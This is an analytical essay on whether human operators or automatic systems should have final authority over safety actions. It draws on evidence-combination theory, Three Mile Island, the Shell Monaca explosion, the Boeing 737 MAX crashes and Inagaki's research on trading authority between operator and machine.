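Suppose the readings from a plant's instruments give a weight of 0.2 to danger, 0.5 to safe and 0.3 to unknown, and the plant should stop if the figure for danger exceeds 0.4. The fault-warning rule uses belief, which is 0.2, so the plant keeps running. The safety-preservation rule uses plausibility, which includes the unknown weight and is 0.5, so the plant stops. Both rules would stop the plant if the limit were below 0.2, and neither would if it were above 0.5, so the choice between them matters only for limits in between.

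The gap between belief in danger and its plausibility is widest when a sensor stops reporting and all the weight is assigned to "unknown." Belief is then 0 and plausibility is 1. A fault-warning plant, which acts on belief, keeps running whatever its limit, while a safety-preservation plant, which acts on plausibility, always stops. De-energize-to-trip wiring makes the plant stop when the signal is lost.

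The Australian paper acknowledges that some statisticians dispute what these weights mean. It adds that the weights are often not enough to support a decision, so users convert them back into probabilities. One common method divides the unknown weight evenly between danger and safety. In the example, this gives a probability of 0.35 for danger, just under the limit, so the plant keeps running. Engineers who favor the safety-preservation rule would object that this treats half of the missing evidence as support for safety.

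### When two sensors contradict each other

Now suppose that one sensor puts 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on unknown, and a second puts 0.9 on safe and 0.1 on unknown. To combine them, the theory multiplies each weight from the first by each weight from the second:

| | Second sensor: safe (0.9) | Second sensor: unknown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First sensor: danger (0.9)** | contradiction, 0.81 | danger, 0.09 |
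| **First sensor: unknown (0.1)** | safe, 0.09 | unknown, 0.01 |

Most of the weight is now on a contradiction, and theorists disagree about what to do with it. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory weight and divides the rest by 0.19, which gives danger and safe 0.47 each and unknown 0.05. Yager's rule, from the computer scientist Ronald Yager, moves the contradictory weight to "unknown," which leaves danger and safe with 0.09 each and unknown with 0.82.

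Dempster's rule can produce strange results when sources conflict. In a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of a concussion. Each gives a 1 percent chance of a brain tumor. Dempster's rule makes the tumor certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. Yager's rule would leave the diagnosis almost entirely unknown.

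Whether Yager's rule is more cautious than Dempster's depends on the plant's default. A fault-warning plant stops when the belief in danger exceeds a limit. With the limit at 0.4, it stops under Dempster's rule, which gives a belief of 0.47, but keeps running under Yager's, which gives 0.09 even though one of the two sensors reports danger with 90 percent confidence. A safety-preservation plant stops when the plausibility of danger exceeds the limit. That plausibility is 0.53 under Dempster's rule and 0.91 under Yager's, so the plant stops under both rules at a limit of 0.4 but only under Yager's at 0.6.

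Inagaki (1991), in *Interdependence between safety-control policy and multiple-sensor schemes via Dempster-Shafer theory*, proved that this is a general problem. He wrote a formula that contains both rules as special cases. Let c be the weight of the contradiction (0.81 in the example), and let d and s be the products for danger and safe (0.09 each). For a plant that is either in danger or safe, the combined weights are

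danger = (1 + kc)d and safe = (1 + kc)s,

and the rest goes to unknown. The number k sets how far the rule scales up the evidence that remains. Yager's rule has k = 0, and Dempster's has k = 1/(1 − c).

A fault-warning plant stops when (1 + kc)d exceeds the limit, so a larger k makes it stop more readily. A safety-preservation plant stops when 1 − (1 + kc)s exceeds the limit, so a larger k makes it stop less readily. No single value of k gives the most protection under both defaults. An engineer who chooses the combination rule before the default can make the plant less safe even if the sensors stay the same. The formula also produced rules that nobody had considered, according to Inagaki's summary of the project. One goes further than Dempster's rule and would leave only 0.01 on unknown in this example.

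Itoh and Inagaki (1997), in *Optimization of Belief Revision for Safety-control of a Large-complex Plant*, showed that the combination rule that best assures safety does not always give the smallest expected loss. In *Evidential Theoretic Revision of Beliefs under a Mixed Strategy for Safety-Control*, Itoh and Inagaki (1998) considered a decision maker who sometimes follows one default and sometimes the other. In that case, nobody can determine the best combination rule until the readings arrive. Engineers want to fix and test a protection system's behavior in advance, so they have a good reason to choose one default and keep to it.

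The theory does not always favor machines, though. Hasegawa and Inagaki (1994), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach for Supporting Safety-Control Related Decisions*, found that the standard rules cannot always represent what operators know about their own plant, and extended the theory to include that knowledge.

*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) describes networks that combine evidence in this way, and uses Yager's rule because Dempster's makes training unstable. Under Dempster's rule, the training adjustments grow without limit as the contradiction approaches 1, and capping them would suppress the cases of strong conflict that the theory is meant to handle. Inagaki's result suggests that a network using Yager's rule would suit a safety-preservation system. In a fault-warning system, it could turn one sensor's strong evidence of danger into "unknown,"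 and the plant would keep running.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and within seconds a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected roughly 1,000 gallons a minute.

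The operators did not know about the leak. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained not to let that tank fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The relief valve leaked for more than two hours, and much of the core melted.

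The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that the accident would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for keeping operators from blocking a protective action. The automatic system only had to respond to low pressure, without diagnosing the cause. The crew had many more instruments but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

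One of those instruments was a light on the control panel. It went out when the valve lost the electric power that held it open, and the crew concluded that the valve had closed. A light that came on only when a sensor confirmed closure would have stayed dark and raised doubts. *Probabilistic Analysis of Alarm Subsystems with Different Types of Human Interface* (Wang and Inagaki, 1993) analyzes displays that signal a fault and displays that signal safety, and proves that the right pairing of display and default rule can minimize false trips and missed dangers at the same time.

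Besides faulting the crew, the commission criticized their training, their procedures, the layout of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, a relief valve had stuck open and operators had cut back the emergency cooling in much the same way. Human judgment also ended the leak at Three Mile Island, when someone who had just arrived for the next shift worked out that the valve was leaking and had a backup valve closed.

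After the accident, the NRC told plants with reactors of the same make to keep emergency injection running until the crew had met specific conditions. One was that the coolant be at least 50°F below its boiling point. This applied the safety-preservation rule to operators, who could turn the pumps off only after showing that it was safe.

### Eleven procedures at Monaca

Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, uses furnaces to turn ethane into ethylene. In June 2025, staff were returning one furnace to service after cleaning. Two closed valves in series separated it from a tower that held flammable gas from four other furnaces. A process control engineer who had never done the task before opened the wrong valve, which left both valves open. Six minutes later, the gas reached the furnace's lit pilot flames and exploded, according to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*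 (gHale, 2026). The explosion killed no one and caused an estimated $95 million in damage.

Shell's hazard analyses had identified this backflow of gas as potentially fatal. All 11 controls the company relied on to prevent it depended on people knowing and following the rules. The firm that licensed the furnace technology had supplied an engineered control that would have prevented backflow, but Shell had not set up the control panel for use at this step. The screen for operating the valves showed three nearly identical valves with tags that differed only in the last digit, and it did not require confirmation.

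The eleven controls are not fully independent, because a single cause, such as an engineer who doesn't know the equipment, can defeat many of them at once. This is a common-cause failure, with a person as the shared cause. If the controls were independent and each caught only half of all mistakes, about one mistake in 2,000 would get past them all.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents in the US, drew the same lesson in *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026). It recommends an engineered control against backflow "during all modes of furnace operation." It also tells Shell to find every hazard that the plant guards against only with procedures, and to add an engineered control or a safer design wherever the result could be death, serious injury or substantial damage. CSB's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016) quotes the principle from Trevor Kletz,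 a chemical engineer who wrote widely on accidents: "accidental operation of a valve should not be allowed to result in explosion."

The Monaca explosion supports limiting what operators can do better than it supports shutting down on doubt, because nobody had any doubt until the gas ignited. An interlock that kept the second valve closed would have overridden a human command and prevented the explosion. Separating safety from control did not help, since the engineer sent the command through the safety system's own screen. Explosion investigations also leave out the occasions on which procedures worked. Chemical Processing reports that the board's chairman, Steve Owens, put part of the blame on inexperience and a confusing display, and better training and a clearer screen might have been enough that day.

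### False trips and the price of voting

The obvious objection to shutting down on doubt is that doubt is common, so many shutdowns will be unnecessary. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses 24,000 megawatt-hours, worth $1.2 million at $50 each. Every shutdown also puts thermal stress on pipes and vessels and relies on backup equipment that may fail. Crews who see too many unnecessary shutdowns may start to bypass the protection.

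Engineers reply that voting removes most false trips. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each sensor detects 99 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 safe check out of 1,000, and that the sensors fail independently. With two-out-of-three voting, the system misses a danger if at least two sensors miss it. Exactly two do so with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and all three with probability 0.01³, which comes to about 0.0003. Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 gives the probability of a false trip, about 0.000003. The same method works for other arrangements:

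| The plant trips if an alarm comes from | Missed per million dangers | False trips per million safe checks |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 100 | 2,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 19,900 | 1 |
| At least two of three | 298 | 3 |
| Any of three | 1 | 3,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer dangers and causes fewer false trips than a single sensor. However, it misses about three times as many dangers as a system that trips on either of two sensors, and about 300 times as many as one that trips on any of three. The best choice depends on the losses from missed dangers and false trips, and Kohda derived a rule for finding the combination of sensors that minimizes the expected loss from both. When danger is present in 1 of 10,000 checks, tripping on either of two sensors is better than two-out-of-three voting only if a missed danger causes more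 than about 100,000 times the loss of a false trip.

Common-cause faults narrow the gap in missed dangers between two-out-of-three voting and tripping on any alarm. If 5 percent of each sensor's misses come from a fault that blinds all three, two-out-of-three voting misses about 770 dangers per million and tripping on any alarm misses about 500. The 300-fold difference that would exist without such faults nearly disappears, but tripping on any alarm still causes a thousand times as many false trips.

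Even with voting, the system needs one of the two defaults when one of its three sensors goes silent. If it counts the silent sensor as a vote to trip, an alarm from either of the other two will stop the plant. If it ignores the silent sensor, both of the others have to agree. In the table, the first method misses 100 dangers per million and the second misses 19,900. US reactors generally have to put a failed channel into its tripped state within a set time, which is the safety-preservation choice.

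Voting also affects whether operators should be able to block a trip. Suppose the plant where a false trip costs 1 and a missed danger costs 100 makes a million checks, 100 of which involve real danger. Suppose also that its operators would correctly block half of the false trips and wrongly block one real trip in 50. With a single sensor, there are about 1,000 false trips, so blocking saves 500 and loses about 200, and the operators should have the power. With two-out-of-three voting, there are only 3 false trips, so blocking saves 1.5 and still loses about 200, and they should not.

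If 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms also came from a cause that affects all three, the number of false trips would rise to about 53, and blocking half would prevent about 26. The power to block would then be worthwhile only if operators wrongly blocked fewer than about one real trip in 380. The case for taking that power away is therefore strongest in plants with good, independent sensors that measure the right thing, and much weaker where the trip depends on a single instrument.

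## The case for leaving the last word to the operator

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function that relied on one instrument repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots pulled up. These crashes are the main example cited by engineers and psychologists who want the operator to have final authority, though the principle is much older.

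### Human-centered automation

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) gave an early and full statement of the principle that the human operator must be in command. Charles Billings, who worked on aviation safety at NASA, drew several other requirements from it. To command a flight, an operator must be involved in it, and to be involved, the operator must be informed. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably, because nobody can recognize a malfunction without knowing what normal operation looks like. Billings also wanted the machine to monitor the operator, since people make mistakes too.

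He wrote that designers must automate any task so urgent that people may be unable to do it well. He would even let a machine take command in situations its designers have defined in advance, provided the pilot can easily override it. He therefore disagrees with defenders of automatic shutdown mainly about what should happen once a person objects.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, made this principle an official requirement. Its design standard forbids automated systems from removing the user from command, on the grounds that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

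### What designers cannot foresee

In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The crew had no procedure for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

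Billings cites this flight as a failure that nobody predicted. He argues that people can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and work by analogy when their experience doesn't cover a problem. In 1991 he thought computers could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains. Software has improved greatly since then, but a designer still cannot test a protective function against a situation nobody has thought of.

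No automatic system was counteracting the DC-10 crew's actions, so the example supports keeping skilled people in the cockpit more than it supports letting them block a protective action. Operators may also misread a situation they were not trained for, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. Billings himself calls human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents and credits ground proximity warnings with sharply reducing the number of crews who flew sound aircraft into the ground.

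### Gemini 6A

A person may also have information that no sensor supplies. On December 12, 1965, Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford were in the Gemini 6A spacecraft on top of a Titan II rocket when its engines lit and then shut down after little more than a second. An electrical plug meant to pull out at liftoff had dropped out early, which started the mission clock as if the rocket had left the pad. If the rocket had risen even slightly, it would fall back and probably explode, and the mission rules called for Schirra to fire the ejection seats in that case.

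Schirra had felt no movement, so he did not eject. The rocket was still standing on the pad, and three days later it carried both men into orbit.

The threshold formula shows why one sensation could matter so much. Ejecting was dangerous in itself, because the seats accelerated violently and pure oxygen had soaked the cabin. Say that a needless ejection costs 20, that staying aboard a falling rocket costs 100, and that ejecting from one still costs 20. Ejecting is then better only if the probability of a fall is above 20 percent. Suppose that the clock and the shutdown together made a fall as likely as not, and that an astronaut would fail to notice a real liftoff one time in 20. Feeling nothing then cuts the probability to about 5 percent. (The figures are illustrative.)

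The Gemini designers had left the decision to eject to the crew, so Schirra was not overriding a machine. An automatic system that fired the seats whenever the engines shut down after a liftoff signal would have ejected both men needlessly. An engineer could have prevented that by adding a motion sensor, but only after realizing that the plug might fall out.

### What MCAS sensed and did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to lift the nose when it is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the new aircraft handle like the earlier ones. MCAS used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, but MCAS read only one vane on any one flight.

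If that vane showed a high angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation lasted about nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS with their own trim switches, which move the same stabilizer, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing disabled that cutoff for MCAS because it had to work while a pilot was pulling. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

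Airline crews very rarely fly at the angles MCAS was meant for. If they do so on one flight in a million, and a vane fails with a high reading on one flight in 100,000, about ten of every eleven activations would be false. A single extreme reading therefore deserved as little trust as it did at the earthquake station in Chiba.

The first aircraft to crash belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. Its left vane read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS acted more than 20 times, and for about six minutes the captain kept trimming the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed for shorter periods, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

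The previous evening, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They used two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely at Jakarta. This is the best evidence in the affair for letting operators shut off an automatic system.

### Flight 302, second by second

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told crews to use those switches if the stabilizer kept moving by itself. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), from Ethiopia's accident investigators, gives the timing. The stabilizer's position is measured in units, where 0 is the furthest nose-down setting.

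| Seconds from the first MCAS activation | Event |
|---|---|
| −76 | Left vane's reading goes wrong and soon reaches 74.5°, against about 15° on the right; the stall warning starts to shake the captain's control column |
| 0 | MCAS moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1 in 9 seconds |
| 14 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 |
| 22 | MCAS acts again |
| 28 | Captain trims up for 9 seconds, which stops MCAS early |
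| 38 | Crew cuts power to the stabilizer motor, with the stabilizer at 2.3 |
| 43 | MCAS commands nose down a third time, but the stabilizer doesn't move |
| 107 | First officer offers to trim by hand, and 9 seconds later says it is not working |
| 191 | Crew has restored power and trims up briefly, twice |
| 201 | MCAS acts a fourth time and moves the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 224 | Recording ends |

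MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 units in 9 seconds. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved it only about 0.2 units a second, so undoing one full activation meant holding a switch for more than 12 seconds. If the captain had made only 2-second corrections, two activations would have driven the stabilizer to its limit. When the crew cut power to the stabilizer, it was still 2.3 units below its earlier position. To bring it back before cutting the power, they would have needed to hold the switch for another 11 or 12 seconds.

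Cutting the power stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutoff switches had disabled only the automatic commands. The Ethiopian crew could now trim only with a hand wheel. The aircraft was already flying at 332 knots and soon passed its 340-knot limit. At that speed, the air pressed so hard on the tail that the first officer could not turn the wheel enough. During this phase the crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. They restored the power to get their electric trim back, which also re-enabled MCAS.

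US certification guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would recognize a fault of this kind within about one second and begin the right response about three seconds later. A US House committee later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The Ethiopian crew cut the power after 38 seconds. By then they had also dealt with a shaking control column, conflicting airspeed readings and warnings that they were too close to the ground. The failed vane caused most of these alarms, so the fault that set off MCAS also made it harder for the crew to work out what was wrong.

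The investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, EAIB gives the probable cause as MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, which resulted from the bad reading. The US NTSB accepts that MCAS pushed the nose down but thinks a bird probably broke off the vane. It also notes that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French agency BEA, lists inappropriate crew actions among the events that led to the crash. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records, and the extra speed made the stabilizer harder to move.

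Even if the crew made mistakes, the crash shows that final authority is of little use without the means to exercise it. The pilots were entitled to switch MCAS off, and they did, but the only tool they had left was too weak to undo what MCAS had already done. Defenders of automatic shutdown can fairly reply that no competent protection engineer would have let one sensor trigger such a powerful action. A plant that required two of three sensors to agree would have ignored the broken vane.

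### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Before the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both vanes and shut off for the rest of the flight if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. Pilots must also practice the failure in a simulator.

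The new MCAS follows the fault-warning rule by doing nothing when its sensor readings conflict. That makes sense here because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, argue that always favoring either the pilot or the machine can be catastrophic when the favored one is wrong. Their earlier version, *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023), calls the redesign the wrong solution because it gave pilots so much control that MCAS may no longer prevent a stall caused by their own dangerous inputs. The objection is sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on how often pilots pull up dangerously compared with how often a machine would wrongly decide that they had. The two crashes are evidence only about the machine's errors.

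### Who takes the blame

Another argument is that a person who answers for the result must be able to decide what happens. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Sidney Dekker applies this to air traffic control, arguing that whoever remains responsible for safety must keep the authority to ensure it. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and another leading advocate of human-centered automation, warned in slides titled *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (Woods, 2015) that autonomy creates gaps between responsibility and authority.

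The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result of such a gap a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. To prevent erratic driving, Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control and relied on the operator to step in, but the system was not designed to alert her. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so there were grounds for blaming her. But even an attentive operator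 would have had very little time left to act once the software identified the need to brake.

The argument from responsibility shows only that responsibility and authority should go together. Giving the operator the last word is one way to achieve that. Another is to let the machine decide and hold its manufacturer responsible for the result.

### What the law requires

Road law has moved toward the second solution. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allows systems that influence the driving if the driver can override them or switch them off. It also allows systems that the driver cannot override, if they meet United Nations technical rules. Under another amendment, in force since July 2022, an automated driving system satisfies the requirement for a driver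 if it complies with the law of the country where it operates.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design the AI systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as managing road traffic and supplying electricity, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

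Article 14 does not apply directly to the AI in cars, aircraft, trains or ships, which have their own EU safety laws. The Act only requires the Commission to take the oversight rules into account when adding to those laws. Conventional trips, such as a relay that opens at 12 bar, are also outside the Act because they are not AI.

A stop button alone may not give the overseer much control. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people need to see what the system is doing, choose among possible interventions, and be able to undo them, ideally with the machine then resuming its work. By this standard, the 737 MAX's cutoff switches were poorly designed, because they disabled the pilots' electric trim along with the faulty automation. Herrmann also notes that, according to EU guidelines, human intervention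 in every decision may be neither possible nor desirable.

Having a person in charge can also create a false sense of safety. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how people favor a system's output even when evidence contradicts it, which weakens their ability to control the system. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, extends his warnings to software agents and asks how designers can make them work with people when something goes wrong.

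### People who need help may be too busy to ask

Inagaki quotes a 1988 objection by the systems engineer William Rouse, who argued that people with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. If the operator has to approve every intervention, help will tend to arrive when it is least needed.

The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In a 1991 experiment, people managed their resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to hand a tracking task to a computer. In a 1993 experiment, performance suffered slightly when the computer took over on its own. But a 1994 experiment showed that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial if their workload might change abruptly, and in another experiment, tired people were less likely to turn on the automation when they were supposed to use it. An emergency usually brings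 stress and a sudden rise in workload, so the last two results are closer to Rouse's case. All four experiments used artificial tasks that put no one in danger.

Defenders of human authority reply that designers can reduce the operator's burden without taking over the decision, for example by holding back distracting information. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell on some aircraft stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached decision speed. This lets the pilots fly first and deal with the fire afterwards.

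Another approach is to warn earlier. The original ground proximity system relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position with a worldwide terrain database, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. It also colors the terrain on the navigation display red, amber or green according to its height.

Billings suggested that the machine should prompt the pilot for confirmation before carrying out an action that is almost certainly a mistake, such as closing the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft in flight, which crews had done at least twice. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype cockpit in which the automation monitors the pilot and steps in when necessary, so that the pilot stays practiced and involved.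 This answers Rouse better than a display could, but the pilot loses some control over when help arrives.

### When a second or two remain

Suppose a typical crew needs 10 seconds to respond, and that two crews in three take between half and twice as long (a lognormal distribution). A better display cuts the typical time to 5 seconds. The chance that a crew runs out of time is then:

| Time available | Typical response 10 seconds | Typical response 5 seconds |
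|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 16% |
| 2 seconds | 99% | 91% |

If a better display is combined with a warning 20 seconds earlier, the chance of running out of time falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. This is a strong reply to Rouse wherever the danger develops slowly enough to predict, as with terrain and many faults in process plants. With 2 seconds left, the better display saves only about one crew in twelve. A designer also cannot provide an earlier warning if a child runs into the road or an engine fails just before the decision speed.

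A trained person can act within 2 seconds if someone has already made the decision. For example, pilots who lose an engine during takeoff follow a rule to stop below the decision speed and continue above it. However, Inagaki has proved that the computer should sometimes decide instead. Billings's exception for situations defined in advance covers these cases, allowing the machine to act first as long as the operator can override it.

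The redesigned MCAS shows how an operator can keep the last word. It acts once, with limited force, and the pilot can reverse the result. The same arrangement would suit a brake or a steering correction, where a false alarm causes a second of unwanted motion. It would not suit an ejection seat, because nobody can undo an ejection. Designers there have to choose in advance between a machine that may fire needlessly and a person who may be too slow.

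## The case for giving the machine authority as time runs out

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, thinks designers need not give final authority permanently to either the human or the machine. A pilot could have it for most of a takeoff, and a computer could have it for the last second or two. This is the trading of authority mentioned earlier, and authority can pass in either direction. Inagaki distinguishes trading from sharing, in which the human and the machine work on the task at the same time, as when power steering adds to the force of the driver's hands.

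Inagaki (2004), in *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, uses an argument from optimization theory. Requiring that a person always decide constrains the design, as does requiring that a computer always decide. Removing a constraint cannot make the best available solution worse, so the best design that lets the person and computer trade authority is at least as good as the best one that forbids it.

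The argument is valid but proves little by itself. Designers still have to find that best design, which requires knowing when the human or the machine does better and accounting for the confusion that a change of control can cause. Inagaki has therefore worked through particular cases.

### An engine alarm near V1

V1 is the decision speed for a takeoff. It is the highest speed at which pilots can start to brake and still stop on the remaining runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue with a failed engine and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and the day's conditions.

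The rule is to stop below V1 and continue above it, but the pilot has only a second or two to apply it. An "Engine failure" message doesn't help much, because the pilot should stop if it appears just before V1 but continue if it appears just after. Figures from the 1990s suggest that crews abandoned about one takeoff in 3,000, and that one in 1,000 of those ended in a runway overrun. In 58 percent of the overruns, the crew began to stop above V1. Crews could have avoided about 80 percent of the overruns by continuing the takeoff or by braking correctly.

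Inagaki built a probability model of the decision on these assumptions:

- The engine alert is sometimes false.
- The pilot needs time to notice the alert, analyze it and act.
- The pilot may misjudge the situation, because a blown tire or a bird strike can look like an engine failure.
- The pilot may be unable to decide whether the alert is true, and then either trusts it or distrusts it as a matter of policy.
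- The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the aircraft's speed.

He then compared the expected loss after an alert when a computer decides and when a pilot does.

| When the alert comes | Who can start to stop by V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Computer and pilot | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Computer, and the pilot if quick | Depends on the case |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Depends on the case |
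| Almost at V1, slightly later | Neither | Computer, which continues the takeoff |

Far below V1, a computer that acts on every alert also stops for the false ones, while a pilot with time in hand can recognize some of them. In the last row, stopping is no longer safe, and the computer's advantage is that it never tries. Suppose that continuing on one engine costs 5, that stopping too late costs 100, and that one pilot in 20 reacts to the alert by stopping. The expected loss is 5 if the computer decides and about 10 if the pilot does. (The figures are illustrative.)

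This gives the computer only narrow authority. In the one zone where it should clearly decide, it only continues the takeoff, and Inagaki thinks no pilot would accept a computer that aborted a takeoff the pilot was trying to continue. The two middle rows are more contentious because the computer might have to abort against the pilot's wishes there.

A better display also reduces the computer's advantage. In the model, a pilot who sees a plain "Go" does as well as the computer in the last row. A better display makes less difference in the row above, where the pilot would be too late to stop even after reading "Abort" correctly.

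### When the pilot cannot tell whether an alert is true

In the takeoff model, an undecided pilot does better by distrusting the alert and continuing, which matches what airlines teach. *Trust and Intelligence for Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Inagaki, 2001) found that the same policy does not suit other alerts.

A pilot who is unsure whether a ground proximity warning is real should trust it and climb, as airlines teach. A needless climb wastes some fuel and time, but ignoring a real warning can send the aircraft into a hillside.

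He was less sure about TCAS, the collision avoidance system. A needless maneuver takes the aircraft off its assigned route, perhaps into crowded airspace where a controller cannot quickly put it back, so trusting the alert is not always best. He said this result needed more study.

In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over southern Germany. The two systems had coordinated their advice, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. Both crews descended, one of them following an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. Disobeying coordinated advice is much more dangerous than making an unnecessary maneuver, because the other aircraft is probably obeying. Inagaki later suggested studying a version of TCAS that would fly the maneuver itself unless the pilot refused. He wanted to keep the pilot's ability to refuse because TCAS can be wrong, for instance by ordering a descent when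 the aircraft is already low.

### What the experiments found

*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) tested the takeoff displays on people. Messages reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a caution reading "Engine Failure." Inagaki adds that, as the model had predicted, better messages alone did not make people's decisions as accurate as they were when the computer could take over the decision.

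An "Abort" message also expires when the aircraft reaches V1, and obeying it a second later would be dangerous. Inagaki and colleagues call such advice time-fragile and argue that it may affect people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They proposed a display that makes the expiry visible, but this gives the pilot one more thing to read in the same second or two.

Inagaki and Itoh report results from three simulators, one for the takeoff decision and two for an industrial process, in which trading authority between operator and computer gave better safety control than leaving the operator in charge throughout. In one of the process experiments, thirty students ran a simulated heating plant while pipes leaked or broke. The computer diagnosed each fault, and its messages were right 100, 90 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the group. In one mode it could only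 warn and advise, while in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down without an order.

The students had far more accidents when the computer could only advise. But the results favored keeping a person in control to avoid needless shutdowns, which became more common as the messages became less reliable. The students also lost less water than the computer when the fault was small and the messages were reliable. When a pipe broke completely, the computer lost less water no matter how reliable the messages were.

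That agrees with the takeoff model, in which the person does better when there is time to doubt the alert and the computer does better when there isn't. The evidence is thin, though, because the participants were students, nobody was in danger, and the researchers who ran the experiments had also proposed the idea.

Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated the response to a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, varying the reliability of operators and machines. On average, the crew finished soonest when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it (level 6 on the scale described earlier). Operators had the lightest mental workload when the computer acted and reported afterwards (level 7). Both levels are above 5, so the operator may lose final authority.

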